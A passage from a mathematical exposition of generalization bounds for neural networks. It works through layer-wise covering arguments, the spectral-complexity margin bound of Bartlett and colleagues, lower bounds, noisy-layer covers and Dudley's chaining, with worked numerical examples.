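where the distance is the largest Euclidean output error on any example. Graf and colleagues trace the factor 64 mainly to Zhang's theorem, whose constants Zhang did not optimize. They also point out that the largest input length is sensitive to outliers. If one of 10,000 inputs has length 100 and the others have length 1, the largest length raises the leading factor by 10,000, while the average squared length only doubles.

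Uniform covers are particularly useful for the output layer of a classifier. The margin changes by at most twice the largest change in any one score, so it is enough to approximate each score separately. With $K$ classes, we can join the $K$ weight vectors into one long vector, whose length is the Frobenius norm of the matrix. Each input then becomes $K$ long inputs, one per class, with zeros in the positions that belong to the other classes. The correction argument gives an entropy of at most

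$$\frac{\|A\|_F^2\,r^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(2nK+1).$$

If each of 100 classes has a weight vector of length 1, the Frobenius norm is 10 and the (2,1) norm is 100, so using the Frobenius norm makes the leading factor 100 times smaller. This does not work for hidden layers when we measure the next layer's sensitivity by its spectral norm, because we then have to control the Euclidean length of the whole error vector.

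## Joining the layer covers into a cover of the network

The first layer of a network receives the training inputs, which are fixed, so we can cover its outputs directly. The second layer receives the first layer's outputs, which change with the first layer's weights. Bartlett and colleagues therefore build the covers in order from the input, with a separate cover of each layer for every approximation of the layers before it.

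In this section, weight matrices again multiply from the left, and the $n$ training inputs are the columns of $X$. We still measure the distance between signals in the Frobenius norm over the whole sample.

### A tree of covers

1. Choose a radius $\varepsilon_i$ for each layer.
2. Build an $\varepsilon_1$-cover of the products $A_1X$, where $A_1$ ranges over all permitted matrices.
3. Apply the activation $\sigma_1$ to each member. Each result $\hat G_1$ approximates the first layer's output on the whole training set.
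4. For each $\hat G_1$, build an $\varepsilon_2$-cover of the products $A_2\hat G_1$.
5. Continue in the same way up to the last layer.

The resulting covers form a tree. Each path from the root to a leaf contains one approximation per layer, and the leaf is an approximate output of the whole network. If the first cover has 1,000 members and each cover of the second layer has at most 2,000, the two-layer cover has at most two million. Because the sizes multiply, the metric entropies add, giving at most $6.9+7.6=14.5$.

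In general, let $N_i$ be the largest number of members that any cover of layer $i$ needs, whatever permitted weights the earlier layers have. The tree then has at most $N_1N_2\cdots N_L$ leaves. By the error recursion for perturbed networks, some leaf lies within

$$\tau=\sum_{j=1}^L\varepsilon_j\,\rho_j\prod_{l>j}\rho_ls_l$$

of the output of any given network in the class.

The second layer's cover uses the approximate signal $\hat G_1$ because there are only finitely many of these, while the exact signals $G_1$ form an infinite set. This is enough because the error recursion only requires $A_2$ and its replacement to agree closely on the approximate signal. The same matrix $A_2$ can have different approximations in different branches, because each branch only has to reproduce the effect of $A_2$ on one signal.

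A single list for the second layer would have to work for every signal at once. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, compose covers this way in a simpler setting. If the outer functions have Lipschitz constant 1, a uniform cover of them and an empirical cover of the inner functions, both at radius $\varepsilon/2$, give an empirical cover of the compositions at radius $\varepsilon$. Their outer functions take one real number as input, so the uniform cover is small. For a layer with $W$ inputs, we would have to approximate the weight matrix itself, and the bound from Maurey's lemma would then be up to $W$ times as large.

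### Why the covers must be proper

The number of elements in each layer's cover depends on the norm of the signal entering that layer. If all the earlier matrices satisfy their spectral norm limits, the signal entering layer $i$ has Frobenius norm at most $\|X\|_F\prod_{j<i}\rho_js_j$. This bound must also hold for the approximate signals. In a proper cover, every member comes from permitted matrices, so the bound holds.

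Moving the sampled matrices from Maurey's lemma into the class multiplies the entropy bound by up to four, a factor the printed theorem omits.

We can avoid most of this increase by leaving the centres outside the class and discarding any farther than $\varepsilon_i$ from every permitted product. The remaining approximate signals are close to permitted ones, so their norms can exceed the limits only slightly. If the final error $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of the largest possible output norm, $\|X\|_F\prod_j\rho_js_j$, the norms exceed their limits by at most 10 percent and the entropy bound rises by at most 21 percent. The resulting cover of the network is external.

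### Dividing the error among the layers

The radii $\varepsilon_i$ are free as long as the total error $\tau$ stays within $\varepsilon$. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of the final error that we allow layer $i$, with the shares adding up to 1. Since the layers above amplify the error from layer $i$, its radius must be

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{\alpha_i\,\varepsilon}{\rho_i\prod_{j>i}\rho_js_j}.$$

By the matrix covering lemma, the entropy of this layer's cover is at most $\ln(2W^2)$ times $b_i^2$ times the squared signal norm, divided by $\varepsilon_i^2$. Substituting the signal bound and the radius gives

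$$\frac{\|X\|_F^2\ln(2W^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L\rho_j^2s_j^2\Big)\frac{c_i^2}{\alpha_i^2},\qquad c_i=\frac{b_i}{s_i}.$$

Everything except the last fraction is the same for every layer, so the best shares minimise $\sum_ic_i^2/\alpha_i^2$. At the minimum, moving a little of the error allowance from one layer to another must not change the total. The derivative of $c_i^2/\alpha_i^2$ is $-2c_i^2/\alpha_i^3$, so $c_i^2/\alpha_i^3$ must be equal for all layers, and $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $c_i^{2/3}$. With $S=\sum_jc_j^{2/3}$ and $\alpha_i=c_i^{2/3}/S$, the minimum is

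$$\sum_i\frac{c_i^2}{\alpha_i^2}=S^2\sum_ic_i^{2/3}=\Big(\sum_ic_i^{2/3}\Big)^3 .$$

Suppose two layers have ratios $c_1=1$ and $c_2=8$. Their two-thirds powers are 1 and 4, so the second layer should get four times as much of the error as the first.

| Division of the error | Shares | Cost of layer 1 | Cost of layer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1/5 and 4/5 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Equal | 1/2 and 1/2 | 4 | 256 | 260 |
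| In proportion to $c_i$ | 1/9 and 8/9 | 81 | 81 | 162 |

Splitting the error equally requires too much accuracy in the second layer, which is harder to cover. Splitting it in proportion to $c_i$ makes the layers' covers equal in size but leaves the first layer too little of the error.

Equal shares give a total of $L^2\sum_ic_i^2$, whose square root is $L(\sum_ic_i^2)^{1/2}$. The 2017 PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro contains a factor of this form, with $\sqrt W$ times the Frobenius norm in place of the (2,1) norm. Bartlett and colleagues show that their bound is never larger than this one, up to logarithmic factors. Compared with equal shares, the optimal shares reduce the entropy bound by a factor of up to $L^2$ when one $c_i$ is much larger than the others, and make no difference when all the $c_i$ are equal.

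With equal ratios the minimum is $L^3c^2$. One factor of $L$ comes from adding the entropies of $L$ covers, and the other two come from giving each layer only $1/L$ of the error.

### The covering bound and the spectral complexity

Adding up the layers gives the covering bound for the whole network. Let $\mathcal H_X$ be the set of outputs on the training data of all networks whose matrices satisfy the limits $s_i$ and $b_i$. Apart from the correction for proper covers, its entropy satisfies

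$$\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal H_X,\|\cdot\|_F)\le\frac{\|X\|_F^2\ln(2W^2)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j^2\rho_j^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3 .$$

| Factor | Source |
|---|---|
| $\Vert X\Vert_F^2/\varepsilon^2$ | The number of draws in Maurey's lemma grows with the square of the signal norm divided by the radius. |
| $\ln(2W^2)$ | Each draw selects one of at most $W^2$ matrix entries and a sign. |
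| $\prod_js_j^2\rho_j^2$ | The layers below lengthen the signal and the layers above amplify the error. |
| $b_i/s_i$ | The limit $b_i$ sets the size of the set of matrices to cover. Dividing by $s_i$ removes the layer's own norm from the product. |
| Powers $2/3$ and $3$ | These come from the optimal division of the error. |

If we replace the limits by the norms of one particular network, the square root of the last two factors in the formula becomes what Bartlett and colleagues call its spectral complexity:

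$$R_A=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\rho_i\|A_i\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|A_i-M_i\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $M_i$ is the reference matrix of layer $i$. The entropy is at most $\|X\|_F^2R^2\ln(2W^2)/\varepsilon^2$, where $R$ is the same expression computed from the limits.

In the two-layer example with ReLU activations, spectral norms of 1, widths of 1,000 and inputs of length 1, the entropy bound at a root-mean-square error of 0.1 is $14.5\times100\times125\approx181{,}000$. If every weight in both matrices doubles, the ratios $b_i/s_i$ stay the same, but the product of squared spectral norms rises from 1 to 16 and the bound grows to 2.9 million.

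The choice of reference matrices can make a large difference. The $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ identity matrix has spectral norm 1 and (2,1) norm 1,000, so a layer that leaves its input unchanged has a ratio of 1,000 if the reference is zero and 0 if the reference is the identity. This is why Bartlett and colleagues recommend the identity as a reference for networks with skip connections. The spectral norm of such a layer still enters the product in full.

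With zero reference matrices and ReLU activations, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing another's by the same constant changes neither the function nor $R_A$. Nonzero references break the invariance of $R_A$, because rescaling a weight matrix changes its relative distance from its reference.

The proof of the composition lemma also works with norms other than the Frobenius and spectral norms. It needs only a norm for the signals, an operator norm to bound how much each layer can amplify the error from earlier layers, and a way to cover the products $A_i\hat G_{i-1}$. Bartlett and colleagues say that Bartlett's 1996 analysis corresponds to measuring signals by their largest coordinate and matrices by the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron. They leave open which norms suit trained networks best.

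### Older ways to compose covers

Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 book also combines covers of successive layers, but works neuron by neuron and covers the parameters themselves. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, restate the result for sigmoid networks. For $p$ parameters, one output and absolute weights into each neuron that sum to at most $V>1$, the entropy is of order

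$$p\,\ln\frac{n\,p\,V^L}{\varepsilon(V-1)} .$$

In this expression, the number of parameters multiplies the logarithm, and the growth with depth, $V^L$, appears only inside it. Doubling $V$ in a ten-layer network therefore adds at most 6.9 per parameter, but doubling every spectral norm in the newer bound, with the ratios $b_i/s_i$ fixed, multiplies that entropy bound by $4^{10}$, about a million. The newer bound is therefore better only when the norms are moderate and the radius is not too small.

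The same book has a norm-based bound without the number of parameters, of order

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{2L}(2V)^{L^2+L}\log_2(2d)$$

for $d$ inputs and one output. Its proof uses Maurey's lemma to approximate each neuron by an average of $k$ functions from the cover of the layer below, with $k$ proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. A list of $N$ functions gives at most $N^k$ such averages, so every layer multiplies the entropy by $k$. In the tree of covers each layer only adds to the entropy, and the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ stays at 2 for any depth. The older bound has one advantage, which is that the hidden widths do not appear in it even logarithmically.

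### Testing the product of spectral norms

The product of spectral norms can be enormous in a deep network, so it matters whether a better proof could remove it. Bartlett and colleagues show that no proof can remove it from a bound that depends on the weights only through this product. They use a single-output ReLU network that computes a linear function.

Networks whose product of spectral norms is at most $2r$ can compute every linear function $x\mapsto\langle a,x\rangle$ with $\|a\|\le r$. The first layer computes $\langle a,x\rangle$ and $-\langle a,x\rangle$, and the ReLU turns these into the positive and negative parts of $\langle a,x\rangle$. The middle layers pass both values on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first, which recovers $\langle a,x\rangle$. The first matrix has spectral norm at most $\sqrt2\,r$, the middle ones have 1, and the last has $\sqrt2$,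 so the product is at most $2r$.

The Rademacher complexity of these linear functions is

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E\sup_{\|a\|\le r}\Big\langle a,\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_ix_i\Big\rangle=\frac rn\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_ix_i\Big\|\ \ge\ \frac{c\,r\,\|X\|_F}{n}$$

for a constant $c>0$, by the Khintchine–Kahane inequality, a standard estimate for sums with random signs. The printed theorem has $c\,r\,\|X\|_F$ without the division by $n$, although the paper's definition of Rademacher complexity includes it. The printed version cannot be right under that definition. For inputs of length 1 it would give $c\,r\sqrt n$, but no output exceeds the product of the norms, so the complexity cannot grow without limit as $n$ increases. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, restate the result with the division.

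For inputs of length 1, the corrected lower bound is of order $r/\sqrt n$. It contains the product of the norms but not the other factor in the spectral complexity. That factor is about 316 for ten layers with ratios $b_i/s_i$ of 10, and the linear example gives no reason to think it is necessary.

The spectral norm of the product of the matrices cannot replace the product of their spectral norms. For example, suppose the first layer computes $x$ and $-x$ and the second adds its two inputs. The product of the two matrices is zero, but with a ReLU between the layers, the network computes $|x|$.

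Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, argue that lower bounds of this kind reflect the scale of the output more than the complexity of the class. They first object to a similar result for regression, which uses a network of width 1 with a one-dimensional input as its example, and then extend the objection to the spectral-norm lower bounds. They add that these results do not address networks with spectral norms of order 1 or bounded loss functions.

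For the functions $x\mapsto wx$ on positive inputs, raising the limit on $|w|$ from 1 to $2^{50}$ multiplies the Rademacher complexity of the outputs by $2^{50}$. The class can still produce only two patterns of signs on the training set, all positive or all negative. A bounded loss such as the ramp loss removes most of the increase.

The objection is weaker in high dimensions. If the $n$ inputs are perpendicular and have length 1, a linear function with $\|a\|=\gamma\sqrt n$ fits any set of plus and minus labels with outputs of size $\gamma$. A larger norm limit then allows the class to fit more labels at a given margin. But the lower bound concerns the richest networks with a given product of norms, so it does not rule out a better bound that uses other properties of a trained network, such as poor alignment between its layers.

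### More than the scale of the output

Neyshabur and colleagues prove a stronger lower bound for two-layer ReLU networks with $h$ hidden neurons, $h$ inputs and one output. If the only limits are $s_1$ and $s_2$ on the spectral norms and $n\ge h$, then some data set gives a Rademacher complexity of order

$$\frac{s_1s_2\sqrt h\,\|X\|_F}{n}.$$

Linear networks cannot produce the factor $\sqrt h$. Their complexity is at most $s_1s_2\|X\|_F/n$.

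The following construction shows how ReLU networks can do this. Let $h$ be a power of two and let the training inputs be the $h$ coordinate vectors. A Hadamard matrix is a square matrix of plus and minus ones with perpendicular columns. For such $h$, there is one in which every column has at least as many plus ones as minus ones. The first weight matrix is this matrix divided by $\sqrt h$, and every output weight is $1/\sqrt h$, so both layers have spectral norm 1. On each training input, at least $h/2$ neurons output $1/\sqrt h$, so the network's output is at least $1/2$.

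Replacing a column of the first matrix with zeros makes the output on the corresponding input 0, affects no other input, and does not raise the spectral norm. The class can therefore produce any pattern of zeros and values of at least $1/2$ on all $h$ inputs. A linear function of norm 1 can reach $1/2$ on at most four of them. The outputs never exceed 1, so their scale cannot explain the difference. This answers part of Nong and Ledent's objection, since the spectral norms are of order 1, but it concerns the effect of width, not of a product over many layers.

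The kink in the ReLU is essential here because each hidden signal has size $1/\sqrt h$, and a smooth activation is almost linear over such a short range. If we replace the ReLU with $z\mapsto z^2$, the network's output falls to $1/\sqrt h$. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) proves that for sufficiently smooth activations, such as polynomials, limits on spectral norms alone give bounds that do not depend on the width. For some activations, these bounds grow exponentially with the spectral norm.

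Golowich and colleagues also find that a factor of $\sqrt h$ is unavoidable if a bound controls only spectral norms. The factor disappears from their lower bound if the Frobenius norms are limited instead. According to Neyshabur and colleagues, the factor in that result comes from the number of outputs, so it does not apply to networks with a single output. For depths above 1, the example behind the lower bound also needs an activation that does not act on each coordinate separately.

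An upper bound that uses only spectral norms exists but has little practical value. Golowich and colleagues note that every network in the class has a Lipschitz constant of at most $r$, the product of the norm limits, so we can cover the set of all functions that meet this limit. The resulting bound falls with the sample size $n$ as $n^{-1/d}$. With $d = 784$ inputs, a million examples reduce it by less than 2 percent.

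For two-layer networks, Neyshabur and colleagues obtain a tighter result by abandoning the layer as the unit of analysis. With a zero reference matrix, their upper bound on the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses is a constant times

$$\frac{\|X\|_F}{\gamma n}\sum_{j=1}^h\alpha_j\beta_j ,$$

where $\alpha_j$ now limits the outgoing weight of neuron $j$ and $\beta_j$ the length of its incoming weight vector. Their lower bound for the network outputs matches this up to the factor $1/\gamma$ from the loss. In the Hadamard example the sum is $\sqrt h$. Keeping half of the columns gives the first layer a (2,1) norm of about $0.7h$, so the spectral complexity is too large by a factor of at least order $\sqrt h$. They argue that the Lipschitz property of a layer ignores its linear structure, and they leave the extension to deeper networks open.

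### Noise between the layers

The layer covers combine into a cover of the network only because each layer has a bounded Lipschitz constant. Without that condition, composing two classes with small covering numbers can produce a class whose covering number is very large or infinite. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani take the functions $x\mapsto wx$ with $w$ and $x$ between 0 and 1, which have a small covering number, and follow them with the single function $y\mapsto1/y$. The composition $1/(wx)$ has no finite cover, because it grows without limit as $w$ approaches 0. They also construct an inner class that one function covers and an outer class that at most $n+1$ functions cover on $n inputs$, yet covering the composition of the two classes takes at least $2^n$ functions.

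Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani solve the problem by adding Gaussian noise to the signals between layers. Each layer's output is then a random variable, and they measure the distance between two such variables by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two variables' distributions.

1. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ turns closeness in Euclidean distance into closeness in total variation. If two signals differ by $\delta$, their noisy versions differ by at most $\delta/(2\sigma)$.
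2. Applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase their total variation distance, however steep the function is. If the inner cover has error $\varepsilon$ and the outer cover has error $\varepsilon'$, the composed cover has error at most $\varepsilon+\varepsilon'$.
3. Two distributions that are close in total variation have similar means if the outputs are bounded. The total-variation cover therefore gives an ordinary cover of the networks' expected outputs.

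Suppose a unit outputs 1 when its input is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Without noise, inputs of 0.4999 and 0.5001 give outputs of 0 and 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the probabilities of a 1 are about 0.4996 and 0.5004, so the expected outputs differ by about 0.0008. The first step guarantees a difference of at most 0.001.

The outer cover has to work for every distribution that the earlier layers can produce. Without noise, a layer of sigmoid units with arbitrarily large weights has no finite cover of this kind. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani construct one for layers with noise at both the input and the output. They approximate the smoothed input distribution by a mixture of Gaussians and then cover the results. Their entropy bound for a deep network contains no weight norms. It is the number of weights times a logarithm of the depth, widths, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\sigma$, with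 one further logarithm of $n$ for the first layer.

They compared the bounds on networks trained on MNIST, starting from a baseline with three hidden layers of 250 neurons. They estimated how many examples each bound would need to fall below 1. Their own bound needed the fewest, even with noise of standard deviation $10^{-240}$, and the spectral bound did worse than bounds based on network size. Noise as large as 0.2 left the accuracy almost unchanged.

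The comparison leaves out a simpler bound, which comes from counting all the possible weight settings. A weight stored in 64 bits has at most $2^{64}$ possible values, so this count gives an entropy of about 44 per weight at any radius. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma=10^{-240}$, their formula gives about 1,140 for each weight between two hidden layers of the baseline network. With $\sigma=0.1$ it gives about 33, still more than the 22 for a 32-bit weight. The result is therefore more useful as a theorem about real-valued weights of unlimited size than as a tighter bound for networks on a computer.

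Noise has a clearer advantage in recurrent networks, which apply the same layer at every step of a sequence. *On the Role of Noise in the Sample Complexity of Learning Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) builds a cover of such a network from a total-variation cover of one noisy step. The same member of the cover is used at every step, so the network's cover is no larger than the one-step cover. The errors add across steps instead of being multiplied by a Lipschitz constant at each one, so for a sequence of $T$ steps, covering one step with error $\varepsilon/T$ is enough. When the entropy of the one-step cover is logarithmic in the radius, as it is for noisy sigmoid layers, the entropy of the network's cover depends on the sequence length only through $\ln T$. The cover for sigmoid layers extends to other activations that are Lipschitz, monotone and bounded, but not directly to ReLU, whose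 outputs are unbounded.

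## Chaining over scales: from a cover to a generalization bound

To turn an empirical cover into a generalization bound, we use it to bound the Rademacher complexity. We can do this with a single cover or with a sequence of finer and finer covers, which usually gives a better rate.

Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of losses with values between 0 and 1, and let $\eta$ be a radius in the root-mean-square distance $d_n$.

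### One cover

Take an $\eta$-cover of $\mathcal H$ with $N$ members, and for each loss $h$ let $v$ be the nearest member. Then

$$\sum_i\xi_ih(z_i)=\sum_i\xi_i\big(h(z_i)-v(z_i)\big)+\sum_i\xi_iv(z_i).$$

The first sum is at most $n\eta$ for any signs, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second involves only $N$ functions, so Massart's finite-class lemma applies. For $N$ vectors of length at most $r$, the lemma bounds the expected maximum of $\sum_i\xi_iv_i$ by $r\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

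To prove the lemma, let $M$ be the expected maximum and take any $\theta>0$. By Jensen's inequality, $e^{\theta M}$ is at most the sum over the $N$ vectors of

$$\mathbb E\exp\Big(\theta\sum_i\xi_iv_i\Big)=\prod_i\cosh(\theta v_i)\le e^{\theta^2r^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $M\le(\ln N)/\theta+\theta r^2/2$, and $\theta=\sqrt{2\ln N}/r$ gives the lemma.

A vector of $n$ losses has length at most $\sqrt n$. Dividing by $n$, we get the single-scale bound

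$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)\le\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\eta,\mathcal H,d_n)}{n}}.$$

*High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (2026) gives the same bound, multiplied by $n$, for values in an interval of any length.

For a norm-based cover, the entropy has the form $Q^2/\eta^2$, where $Q$ depends on the norms and the margin but not on $n$. (In the summed distance, the entropy is $nQ^2/\varepsilon^2$, because $\|X\|_F^2$ grows in proportion to $n$.) The best radius is $\eta=(\sqrt2\,Q)^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, which gives a bound of about $2.38\sqrt Q\,n^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many examples.

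### Dudley's integral

Each member of a fine cover lies close to a member of a coarser cover, so the two have similar correlations with the random signs. Chaining over scales uses this similarity, whereas the single-scale argument treats the members of the fine cover as if they were unrelated.

1. Let $\eta_k=2^{-k}$ for $k=0,\ldots,m$, and take a smallest cover at each radius. At $\eta_0=1$ one function is enough, since all losses lie between 0 and 1.
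2. For each $h$, let $v_k$ be the nearest member of the cover at radius $\eta_k$, and write
$$h=v_0+\sum_{k=1}^m(v_k-v_{k-1})+(h-v_m).$$
3. The function $v_0$ is the same for every $h$, so its expected correlation with the signs is zero. The remainder $h-v_m$ contributes at most $\eta_m$.
4. The difference $v_k-v_{k-1}$ has root-mean-square size at most $\eta_k+\eta_{k-1}=3\eta_k$. There are at most $N(\eta_k)N(\eta_{k-1})\le N(\eta_k)^2$ such differences, so by Massart's lemma they contribute at most $6\eta_k\sqrt{\ln N(\eta_k)/n}$.

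Adding the steps gives

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)\le\eta_m+\frac6{\sqrt n}\sum_{k=1}^m\eta_k\sqrt{\ln N(\eta_k,\mathcal H,d_n)}.$$

Each fine cover has a large entropy, but chaining multiplies the square root of that entropy by a short distance, whereas the single-scale bound multiplies it by the full range of the losses.

The sum becomes an integral because $\eta_k=2(\eta_k-\eta_{k+1})$ and the covering number can only grow as the radius shrinks. The result is Dudley's entropy integral with a lower cutoff $\alpha$:

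$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)\le\inf_{0<\alpha\le1}\Big(4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\ln N(\eta,\mathcal H,d_n)}\,d\eta\Big).$$

Bartlett and colleagues prove this version in the summed distance. They assume the class contains the zero function, but the chain can start from any fixed function.

### The rate for norm-based covers

With entropy $Q^2/\eta^2$, every step of the chain costs the same, $6Q/\sqrt n$. Halving the radius doubles the square root of the entropy but also halves the distance that multiplies it. An infinite chain would therefore have infinite cost, and the integral of $Q/\eta$ down to zero diverges. The cutoff avoids this by ending the chain once the remaining error is of order $Q/\sqrt n$, after roughly $\log_2(\sqrt n/Q)$ steps. The best cutoff in the integral is $\alpha=3Q/\sqrt n$, which gives

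$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)\le\frac{12Q}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\ln\frac{\sqrt n}{3Q}\Big).$$

The rate improves from $n^{-1/4}$ to $n^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor, but the constants matter at practical sample sizes, as the table shows for $Q=1$.

| Examples | Best single cover | Sum over halving radii | Integral with best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 1 million | 0.075 | 0.050 | 0.082 |
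| 100 million | 0.024 | 0.0070 | 0.011 |
| 10 billion | 0.0075 | 0.00090 | 0.0014 |

The sum gives a tighter bound than a single cover from about 65,000 examples, and the integral does from about 1.6 million. All three bounds depend only on $Q/\sqrt n$, so these sample sizes grow as $Q^2$.

The same calculation works for other growth rates. If the entropy grows as $\eta^{-q}$, a single cover gives a rate of $n^{-1/(q+2)}$, while chaining gives $n^{-1/2}$ for $q<2$ and $n^{-1/q}$ for $q>2$. Norm-based covers have $q=2$, the boundary between the two cases, which is why their chaining bound contains a logarithm. The class of all Lipschitz functions of $d$ inputs has $q=d$, so its bound in the previous section falls only as $n^{-1/d}$.

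### Grid covers gain only a logarithm

For a grid cover the entropy has the form $p\ln(\Lambda/\eta)$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $\Lambda\ge1$ grows with the sensitivity of the losses to the weights. A single cover at radius $1/\sqrt n$ gives

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H)\le\frac1{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{2p\,(\ln\Lambda+\frac12\ln n)}{n}}.$$

The entropy integral now converges at zero, so there is no need for a cutoff. By Jensen's inequality, chaining gives at most

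$$12\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1+\ln\Lambda)}{n}}.$$

Chaining removes $\frac12\ln n$ from under the square root. In the earlier five-layer network of width 100, the logarithm of the sensitivity is about 25, so with a million examples chaining reduces the square root by only about 10 percent, far too little to make up for the larger constant. Even at $\Lambda=1$, where removing this term helps most, the integral bound becomes the smaller one only at about $10^{49}$ examples.

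The dependence on $\Lambda$ matters more. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization Bounds for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a later version of their paper on networks near a norm-one initialization, use a result of Giné and Guillou's for classes of this form. If $\Lambda\ge5$ and $n$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function has a generalization gap of at most

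$$C\sqrt{\frac{p\ln\Lambda+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for a constant $C$. In their networks $\Lambda$ is of order $\beta\lambda e^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the summed distance from initialization and $\lambda$ the Lipschitz constant of the loss. With $\beta=10$ and $\lambda=1$, $\Lambda$ is about 220,000 but the square root of its logarithm is only 3.5.

Long and Sedghi warn that the standard use of Dudley's integral leads to an exponentially worse dependence on $\Lambda$. This happens if we start the chain at radius $\Lambda$, since the integral of $\sqrt{\ln(\Lambda/\eta)}$ from 0 to $\Lambda$ is proportional to $\Lambda$. Starting at radius 1, as we did above, gives the same $\sqrt{\ln\Lambda}$ dependence as Giné and Guillou's result. The linear version is still useful near the initialization, where $\Lambda$ is close to zero, because a bound proportional to $\Lambda\sqrt{p/n}$ shrinks with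 the class.

They also give a faster bound for small training losses, which follows from a theorem of Haussler's. For any $c>0$ there is a constant $C$ such that, for large enough $n$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

$$R(f)\le(1+c)\hat R(f)+C\,\frac{p\ln(\Lambda n)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The reason is that a loss between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ has variance at most $\mu$. A function with small risk therefore has small fluctuations, of order $\sqrt{\mu x}$ with $x=p\ln(\Lambda n)/n$. These can be bounded using $\sqrt{\mu x}\le c\mu+x/(4c)$. If the training loss is zero, only the term of order $1/n$ remains.

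### Assembling the 2017 margin theorem

We can now complete the proof of the margin bound of Bartlett and colleagues. The ramp loss changes by at most $2/\gamma$ per unit change in the score vector, so replacing the scores by their losses multiplies the network's entropy bound by $4/\gamma^2$. The losses then have entropy $nQ^2/\varepsilon^2$ in the summed distance, with

$$Q=\frac{2\|X\|_F\sqrt{\ln(2W^2)}}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\rho_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

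*ECE543 Project Paper* (Yang, 2019), a course paper that works through the proof, explains why this route leads to spectral norms. The bound in Massart's lemma depends on the Euclidean length of the vectors, so the covers must use Euclidean distance, and the matching operator norm is the spectral norm.

Instead of the best cutoff, Bartlett and colleagues use $1/n$ in the summed distance, which makes the logarithm in the integral $\frac32\ln n$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network within the norm limits has an error probability of at most

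$$\hat R_\gamma+\frac8n+\frac{72\,\|X\|_F\ln(2W)\ln n}{\gamma n}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\rho_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat R_\gamma$ is the average ramp loss on the training set. The constant is $72=2\cdot12\cdot\frac32\cdot2$: the Rademacher complexity enters twice, Dudley's integral contributes 12, the cutoff $\frac32$ and the margin the final 2. The printed statement has $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the last term, but the standard result in its proof has $\ln(2/\delta)$, as does Yang's version. Yang also shows that the cutoff $1/\sqrt n$ gives 48 in place of 72, with $\sqrt{\ln(2W^2)}$ in place of $\ln(2W)$. The correction for proper covers can double either constant.

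For the two-layer network from the previous section, with ReLU activations, widths of 1,000, spectral norms of 1, inputs of length 1 and ratios $b_i/s_i$ of 1 and 8, the last bracket is $\sqrt{125}\approx11.2$. With 60,000 examples, a margin of 0.5 and $\delta=0.05$, the confidence term is 0.017 and the complexity term is about 550. The bound is vacuous because no error probability exceeds 1. The complexity term falls below 1 only with about 96 billion examples.

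Much of that number comes from loose constants. With the best cutoff and $\sqrt{\ln(2W^2)}$, 350 million examples are enough. A single cover needs about 15 million, because chaining has no advantage when the bound only has to be below 1. Reducing the complexity term to 0.01 takes about 1,500 trillion examples with a single cover and about 17 trillion with the integral.

### Reading the norms off after training

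The bound so far requires us to fix the limits $s_i$ and $b_i$ before seeing the data, but we know the norms of a trained network only afterwards. Bartlett and colleagues solve this by applying the bound to a countable list of limits at once. They space the limits on each layer's spectral norm and (2,1) distance at multiples of $1/L$, and the list also includes levels for the data norm and the margin.

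The union bound requires the failure probabilities to add up to at most $\delta$. For each norm, level $k$ gets a share $1/(k(k+1))$, and these shares add up to 1. After training, we take the lowest levels above the actual values. The spacing $1/L$ limits the overshoot. If all $L$ spectral norms are 1, rounding them up multiplies their product by at most $(1+1/L)^L<e$, while a spacing of 1 could multiply it by $2^L$.

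The price is a larger confidence term, in which $\ln(1/\delta)$ gains the terms

$$\ln\frac{2n}\gamma+2\ln(2+\|X\|_F)+2\sum_{i=1}^L\Big[\ln\big(2+L\|A_i-M_i\|_{2,1}\big)+\ln\big(2+L\|A_i\|_\sigma\big)\Big].$$

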